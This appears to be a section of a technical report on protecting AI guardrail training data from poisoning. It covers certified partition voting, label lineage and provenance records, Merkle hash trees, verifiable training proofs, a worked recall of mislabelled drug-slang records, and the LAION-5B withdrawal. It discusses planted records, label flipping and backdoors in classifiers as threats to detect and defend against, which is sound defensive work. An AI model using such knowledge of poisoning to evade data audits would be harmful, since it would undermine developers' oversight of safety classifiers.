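Deep Partition Aggregation, the method Levine and Feizi developed, limits the influence of planted records without having to find them. It has three steps:

1. Assign each training record to one of *k* partitions by a fixed rule that depends only on the record itself.
2. Train a separate classifier on each partition.
3. Give every new input to all *k* classifiers and return the answer with the most votes.

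Adding or removing one record changes one partition, and so at most one vote. Suppose 40 of 50 classifiers label a prompt harmful and 10 label it safe. Fifteen planted records could at most tie the vote at 25 each. If ties count as harmful, the method certifies that no 15 additions or removals could have changed the verdict. In general, the certified number is half the gap between the two leading answers, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Editing an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one record and adds another.

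The certificate holds no matter what the planted records contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, as long as adding the hidden feature to an input wouldn't fool classifiers trained on clean data. The certificate guarantees only that the verdict is stable, so if 40 of the 50 classifiers had wrongly called the prompt safe, the method would certify that verdict just as firmly.

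The method reduces accuracy because each classifier trains on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The last column gives the number of additions or removals for which at least half the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
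|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

More partitions raise the highest possible certificate, which is *k*/2. But they make each classifier worse, so the gap in votes between the leading answers can shrink. On the traffic signs, doubling the number of partitions cut the tolerance from 20 changes to 4.

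To certify any classification against 32 planted records, a guardrail would need at least 64 classifiers, each trained on a separate partition of the data, and even then all 64 would have to agree. In a set of 33,000 records, that leaves about 516 per classifier, and a rare category with 60 examples would have roughly one in each partition. Starting from a pretrained model should reduce the accuracy lost by training on so little data. LeanGuard, for example, lost only 1.6 points of F1 when Na trained it on a quarter of its data. But a quarter of the data corresponds to four partitions, which can certify against two planted records at most. With 64 partitions, each copy of LeanGuard would have about 2,000 conversations to train on. Running 64 classifiers on every message would also take about 64 times as much computation.

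Partitioning reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change labels but not texts. Each classifier can then learn general features from all the texts, without labels, and use only the labels in its own partition. On CIFAR-10, this version was 91% accurate with 50 partitions and 89% accurate with 1,000. With 1,000 partitions, it tolerated 392 changed labels. It could suit a developer who writes the prompts in-house and buys the labels from a supplier.

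*Run-Off Election* (2023) later improved the certificates by having all the classifiers choose between the leading answers, but this adds nothing when the only answers are "safe" and "harmful". *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient training method is within a constant factor of the best possible protection. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that voting defences assume the attacker controls only a small part of the training set.

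For guardrail data, it may be better to assign whole sources, rather than single records, to partitions. Otherwise ten variants of one poisoned submission could end up in ten partitions and change ten votes. If all records from one source go into the same partition, a gap of 30 votes protects against 15 compromised sources, however many records each supplied. This extension follows from the same argument, but it makes the partitions uneven in size. It also works only if the developer knows the true source of every record, including records a model generated from someone else's text.

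## Recording lineage and recalling bad data

If a labelling model turns out to be faulty, the developer has to find the records it labelled, the translations and paraphrases made from them, and every guardrail trained on any of these. That is hard unless somebody recorded these connections as they were made. Engineers can often reconstruct how ordinary software was made by rebuilding it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that this doesn't work for trained models, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. The training log is therefore the only authoritative account of how a model was made.

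### Lineage and provenance

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes lineage from provenance, which people often use interchangeably. Lineage is the path data has taken from its sources, through each transformation, to its current location. Provenance includes lineage but also covers who created the data, under what authority, what rights come with it and whether it can be trusted. For example, the lineage of a French prompt might include its translation by a model from an English one, and its provenance would also include the fact that the English prompt came from a customer who had agreed to this use.

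A copyright case in the same book shows why a developer needs both. Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and had to destroy the pirated datasets and certify that no deployed model had trained on them. A developer can identify pirated books from the origin of each copy, but it can support that certification only with a record of which datasets each model trained on.

### What to store for each record

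The fields below are an inference from the tasks in earlier sections, since no published standard sets them out for guardrail data.

| Field | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Record ID and content hash | The hash, a short fingerprint of the text, reveals any later change |
| Source and collector | To remove everything from a compromised supplier or a broken import job |
| Parent records | To apply the inheritance rule and find every variant |
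| Generating model and prompt version | A faulty or compromised generator can affect all its output |
| Every label, with its labeller and date | To find one labeller's work, including labels that others have since replaced |
| Policy version for each label | A label can be right under one policy and wrong under another |
| Tier history, with the rule and evidence for each move | To find promotions that relied on bad evidence |
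| Approver | To check that nobody approved their own labels |
| Datasets and models that used the record | To know what a recall affects |

For a human label, the entry should also record whether the reviewer saw an earlier label, because a blind judgement is better evidence. For a machine label, the developer should store the exact model version if the provider offers one, and otherwise the date, because the model behind a product name can change. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4 recognised prime numbers correctly 84% of the time and, three months later, only 51% of the time. Users had no way to return to the earlier version.

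### One record's history

This invented record began as a staff member's question about cold medicine. A model rewrote it as a request for an illegal drug, in new slang that the labelling model misread.

| Date | Event | Done by | Tier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Writes the text from record 1107 with prompt template 14, and stores its hash | Rewriting model, version 2 | Unresolved |
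| 3 March | Labels it "safe" under policy 6 | Labelling model, version 4.1 | Weakly labelled |
| 10 March | Adds it to dataset 12 as "safe" and trains guardrail 5 | Training job | Weakly labelled |
| 2 April | Labels it "unsafe" under policy 6, without seeing the first label | Reviewer A | Weakly labelled |
| 3 April | Labels it "unsafe" under policy 6, without seeing either label | Reviewer B | Weakly labelled |
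| 6 April | Promotes it under rule 3, citing both reviews and the origin check | Approver C | Trusted |
| 20 April | Adds it to dataset 13 as "unsafe" and trains guardrail 6 | Training job | Trusted |

A database that kept only the current values would show a trusted record labelled "unsafe" that both guardrails had used, but not that guardrail 5 had learned the opposite label. Each training event therefore has to include the label used as well as the record.

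### Why history is only ever added to

The team records each correction as a new row in this history and never edits or deletes existing rows. Software works out the current label and tier by reading the rows in order. This history also lets the team rebuild any dataset as it stood on a given date.

An append-only history also makes tampering easier to detect. The NSA and its partners recommend a cryptographically signed ledger of data changes, in which each person signs their own revisions, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It shows whose key was used to sign a change, but someone may have stolen the key, and the change may still be a mistake.

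The history should include rules as well as data. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that safety thresholds, benchmark gates and promotion criteria should be separate items in the lineage graph, because changing a threshold can change which model a company releases even if the training data and settings stay the same.

Each tier promotion should also link to the rule and audit result behind it. Suppose rule 3 let a batch through with up to two wrong "safe" labels in a sample of 1,500, and the team later decides that it should have allowed none. With those links, one search will list the batches that passed with one or two errors. If someone only changed the number in a settings file, the team may have to audit every batch again. Import settings should be recorded too, because a new routing rule can change what ends up in a dataset without any change to the sources or the training code.

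### Hash trees

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit number. Changing a single character produces a completely different number, and there is no known practical way to make two files with the same one. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, uses this to give a whole dataset one fingerprint:

1. Hash each record's ID, text and label together. These hashes are the leaves of the tree.
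2. Join the leaves in pairs and hash each pair.
3. Repeat with the new hashes until only one is left. This is the root.

For four records with leaf hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*)). If someone changes the third record's label from "unsafe" to "safe", *c* changes, and so do H(*c*, *d*) and the root. Anyone who kept the old root can see that the dataset is different. They can find the altered record by comparing the old and new trees from the top down, following the branch that doesn't match.

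*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) proposes such a tree for recordings of passing vehicles, with each recording's label included in its leaf. The training program recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match the stored root. Dahme also suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, since an attacker who can change both the dataset and the stored root would otherwise go unnoticed.

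A hash tree can also show that one record belongs to a dataset without revealing the others. The developer supplies the record and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the other party recomputes the root. For 33,000 records this takes at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. Showing that a record is absent requires more structure, such as sorting the leaves by ID so that the developer can show the two adjacent leaves it would fall between.

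A matching root proves that the data hasn't changed since the root was computed, but not that the labels were right at that time. A tree covering dataset 12 would preserve the incorrect "safe" label on the drug request along with the correct labels. Dahme's tree has the same limit because it is built after annotation. A dishonest annotation company could flip labels before then, and the root would still match. If the company had signed its work, the signature would at least identify the source later.

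Finding a prompt's variants requires following the links between parents and children. Exact hashes don't help, because adding one space to a prompt changes its hash completely.

### What existing standards can express

Several public formats describe how data and models depend on each other. W3C PROV is a general model of provenance from the web's main standards body, and OpenLineage is an open standard for reporting what data pipelines do. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for software bills of materials, which list the components of a program. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) propose *TAIBOM*, which extends that idea to AI systems.

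| Format | What it describes | How it could handle one label |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Entities, activities and agents, with links such as "was generated by" | As an entity linked to its labeller |
| OpenLineage | Jobs, their runs, and the datasets each run reads and writes | Only in summary, such as a custom count of labels by source |
| SPDX | Files and packages, with checksums and licences | As part of a file's contents |
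| CycloneDX | Components, including data, with hashes and references | As part of a component's contents |
| TAIBOM | Signed, versioned datasets linked to training code and weights | As part of a signed dataset's contents |

The last column is inferred from Darapaneni and colleagues' descriptions of the first two formats and Safronov and colleagues' comparison of the other three. Only PROV naturally records lineage for single labels, and a developer would still have to define what counts as a policy, a tier or a promotion.

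Lineage recorded at the level of datasets can omit which rows changed, as an example from Darapaneni and colleagues shows. Their pipeline fills in six missing values in a table of heart data and reports each step through OpenLineage. The resulting graph shows that the clean table came from the raw one through a step that filled gaps. The reports include counts of missing values but don't identify the rows with filled-in values. For a guardrail, this would be like knowing that a relabelling job had run but not which prompts it relabelled.

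TAIBOM's creators say it has the strongest links from datasets to models, and they rate it above SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards on all four uses they consider. One of these uses is detecting poisoning, which TAIBOM does by comparing hashes, so it catches only changes made after somebody signed the dataset. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that the right level of detail is still an open question. For now, a sensible arrangement is to keep label histories in the developer's own database, using PROV's terms, and to use one of the other formats to describe whole datasets to outsiders.

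### Proving what a model trained on

Customers and regulators have to trust a developer's logs, and several research systems try to replace that trust with proof. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a training program that keeps a signed record of each step, with fingerprints of the data and the model's weights. A random 1% of steps are rerun as a check. For a 2-billion-parameter model, this took at most 1.19 times as long and 1.11 times as much memory as ordinary training. A verifier can ask whether a given item was in the training data.

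Rerunning 1% of training steps could miss small amounts of hidden data. If a trainer slipped undeclared records into 32 steps, the check would have about a 28% chance of rerunning at least one of them. Rerunning 10% of steps would raise that chance to about 97% and is feasible for a small guardrail. The practical version also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine.

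Other systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, prove that a model came from a committed dataset and a declared procedure. Each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so proving 1,000 steps one after another takes about five to nine hours. Checking the proof takes less than a fifth of a second. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties the model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step.

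*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a model performs on texts that an auditor picks after the model is fixed, and leaves out the training history. Proving this takes 41 to 59 seconds for the covered operations of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Such a proof could support a claim about a guardrail's accuracy, but not about its data. Even a proof that a guardrail was trained on dataset 12 would still be valid if the dataset contained a wrong label.

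### Working through a recall

Suppose a monthly check finds that version 4.2 of the labelling model has been marking new drug slang as safe since June. The team starts with that version's labels and follows the links forward.

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Records that version 4.2 labelled | 24,000 |
| Those about drugs | 1,500 |
| Those whose current label still comes from version 4.2 | 1,200 |
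| Variants that copied a label from any of the 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Guardrails that trained on the affected labels | 7 and 8, plus a compressed copy of 8 |
| Drug-related records that guardrail 7 later labelled | 5,000, not yet used in training |

Reviewers had already relabelled 300 of the 1,500 records, but the recall still has to cover them, because guardrail 7 trained on them before the correction and their variants still have the old label. The current datasets therefore contain 4,200 suspect labels, and guardrail 7 has produced another 5,000. A search that followed only records and their variants would miss those 5,000, because the error reached them through a trained model.

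Compressed copies are also easy to miss because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, they often keep the original model's name even though they are different files. The team should therefore search by file hash. It should also audit a random sample of the other 22,500 records, in case the labelling model is also wrong about topics other than drugs.

Retraining takes time, so the team needs a temporary safeguard the same day. It could send messages containing the slang to reviewers, or lower the guardrail's threshold for those messages. It could also go back to guardrail 6, which was trained before June. That version wasn't trained on the wrong labels, but it may not recognize the slang either, and it lacks the newer versions' training on other attacks. The team should compare the versions on trusted prompts before switching.

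Full retraining is the most thorough remedy. For a small classifier such as LeanGuard, which trained in a single pass over its data, the computation would probably cost less than reviewing the records. Two reviewers spending a minute each on the 4,200 records would need 140 hours between them. Deleting the records would be quicker, but it would leave the guardrail with few examples of the slang.

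**Partial retraining** reuses the parts of a model that the bad data never reached. The best-known design is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which researchers proposed in 2019 to remove people's data from trained models. Like the partition voting in the previous section, it trains a separate model on each part of the data and combines their answers. Each model's data is also added in slices, and a copy of the model is saved after every slice. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last copy saved before the record's slice was added.

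How much retraining this avoids depends on how many partitions contain bad records. With 50 partitions and random assignment, ten bad records would affect about nine partitions on average, since 50 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 9. The 4,200 suspect records would almost certainly affect all 50, so the team would avoid little or no retraining. If it had grouped records by labeller and those from version 4.2 filled five partitions, it would retrain only a tenth of the models.

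Saved copies help most when the bad data came last in training. But the best default for accuracy is to train on weak records first and trusted ones last, and weak records are the most likely to need a recall. A team that follows this order will often have to repeat nearly all of the training. Partial retraining is rarely worth the extra complexity for guardrails, but it makes more sense for a large model that is expensive to train.

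If the bad data came from an honest labelling mistake, continuing to train the current guardrail on the corrected records may be enough. If the team suspects poisoning, it should go back to a copy of the guardrail saved before the data arrived, because clean data added later might not remove a hidden effect. In either case, the team should test the new version on every category of harm and add the recall to the history.

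### The LAION-5B withdrawal

In 2023, the public dataset LAION-5B showed how difficult a recall is without lineage. It had more than 5.85 billion entries and, according to LAION, the non-profit that made it, contained links to images on the web but no images. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some links led to child sexual abuse material. The investigation used both exact hashes and perceptual hashes, which can match an image after small edits, and outside parties verified many of the new finds.

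According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the study found 3,226 suspected instances, and LAION withdrew the dataset. Outside parties had confirmed 1,008 of them. Cleaning the dataset took until August 2024, when LAION (2024) released a revised version made with child-protection organisations. The Decoder reports that the revised version omits 2,236 links, including the 1,008, and that anyone with a derived dataset can use the published metadata to find and remove the same entries. Extending the recall to derived datasets was feasible because every entry had metadata to match against.

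Recalling the models was much harder. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, but Cesarano and Monperrus note that no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford researchers had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for another eight months. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway ML removed it in late August 2024 and described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained models.

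A guardrail developer has an easier task, because most of the affected models will be its own. But once it publishes a dataset or a model, it faces the same problem as LAION. If it keeps a list of known users and asks them to report any models they build, it can at least notify those users.

### Official requirements and advice

The current text of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data governance practices for training data that cover its origin, how the developer collected it, and preparation steps such as annotation, labelling and cleaning. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's summary, which isn't legally binding, leaves out "to the best extent possible". The article doesn't require a history for each label or mention tiers.

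Article 10 covers only high-risk AI systems, and it doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A guardrail on a general chatbot would usually be in neither group, but one built into a high-risk system might be covered, so its developer should get legal advice.

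Since 2 December 2026, another part of the same regulation has banned AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban includes systems not meant for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's introductory text lists "runtime prompt guardrails" and content classification among the possible safeguards. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A provider that relies on a guardrail therefore needs evidence that it works, and trusted test records with a clear history are a good source.

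The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order the providers it supervises to keep data and documents needed for an investigation, so a developer that routinely deletes old label histories should be able to pause those deletions.

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom is advisory. Besides the signed ledger, it recommends signing a dataset on arrival, using hashes to detect changes in storage or transit, and asking outside suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. Such a certificate is weak evidence that the data is free of poisoning, since a supplier who missed the planted records can still sign it honestly.

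### What the records cost

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping everything. Guardrail data often includes real conversations, and people may have a legal right to have theirs deleted, which conflicts with keeping a permanent history. Developers usually solve this by storing the text separately, so they can delete it and keep the rest of the history. An ordinary hash of a short message left in the history can still reveal the message, because anyone can hash likely messages until one matches. Mixing a secret random value into each hash prevents this, as long as the developer deletes that value along with the text.

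The NSA also recommends giving AI output the same sensitivity class as the input, so a paraphrase of a private conversation needs the same protection as the original. Retained logs can end up in court. Darapaneni and colleagues report that a US magistrate ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve all ChatGPT output logs, including those users had deleted. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations.

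Annotators' privacy also needs protection. A developer must know which labels came from the same person to correct that person's mistakes, but a long list of someone's judgements about religion, sex or politics can reveal a lot about them. Oesterling and colleagues, for example, fitted models to annotators' past labels to find out what influences each person. The training team can work with code numbers while a separate team keeps the list of names. A published dataset should use new codes, or give only the type of annotator.

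Companies may also want to keep lineage secret. Cesarano and Monperrus mention licences that forbid disclosure, trade secrets, and the fear that admitting what a model trained on will invite lawsuits. They propose signed statements that confirm one property, such as "no record in this dataset came from supplier X", without revealing the rest. But a signed statement can still be false, and they expect that companies will disclose some properties only if regulation or contracts require it.

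Storage is the smallest of these burdens. If each event takes a kilobyte and each record has 20 events, a history for Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training samples would take about 24 gigabytes. Developers can save space by linking each model to a dataset's root hash instead of to every record. Saved model copies for partial retraining take far more space than the history. With 50 partitions and ten slices in each, a classifier the size of LeanGuard would need nearly 800 gigabytes for the weights alone.

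Staff time probably costs more than storage. There is little evidence about how well these systems work in practice. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, such as provenance records and audit logs, but fewer tested them in realistic production settings. A small team could start by saving the exact dataset behind every guardrail, with the source, labeller, date and policy version of each label. It can add signatures and hash trees later, but if it doesn't record which model version produced a label, it may never be able to find out.
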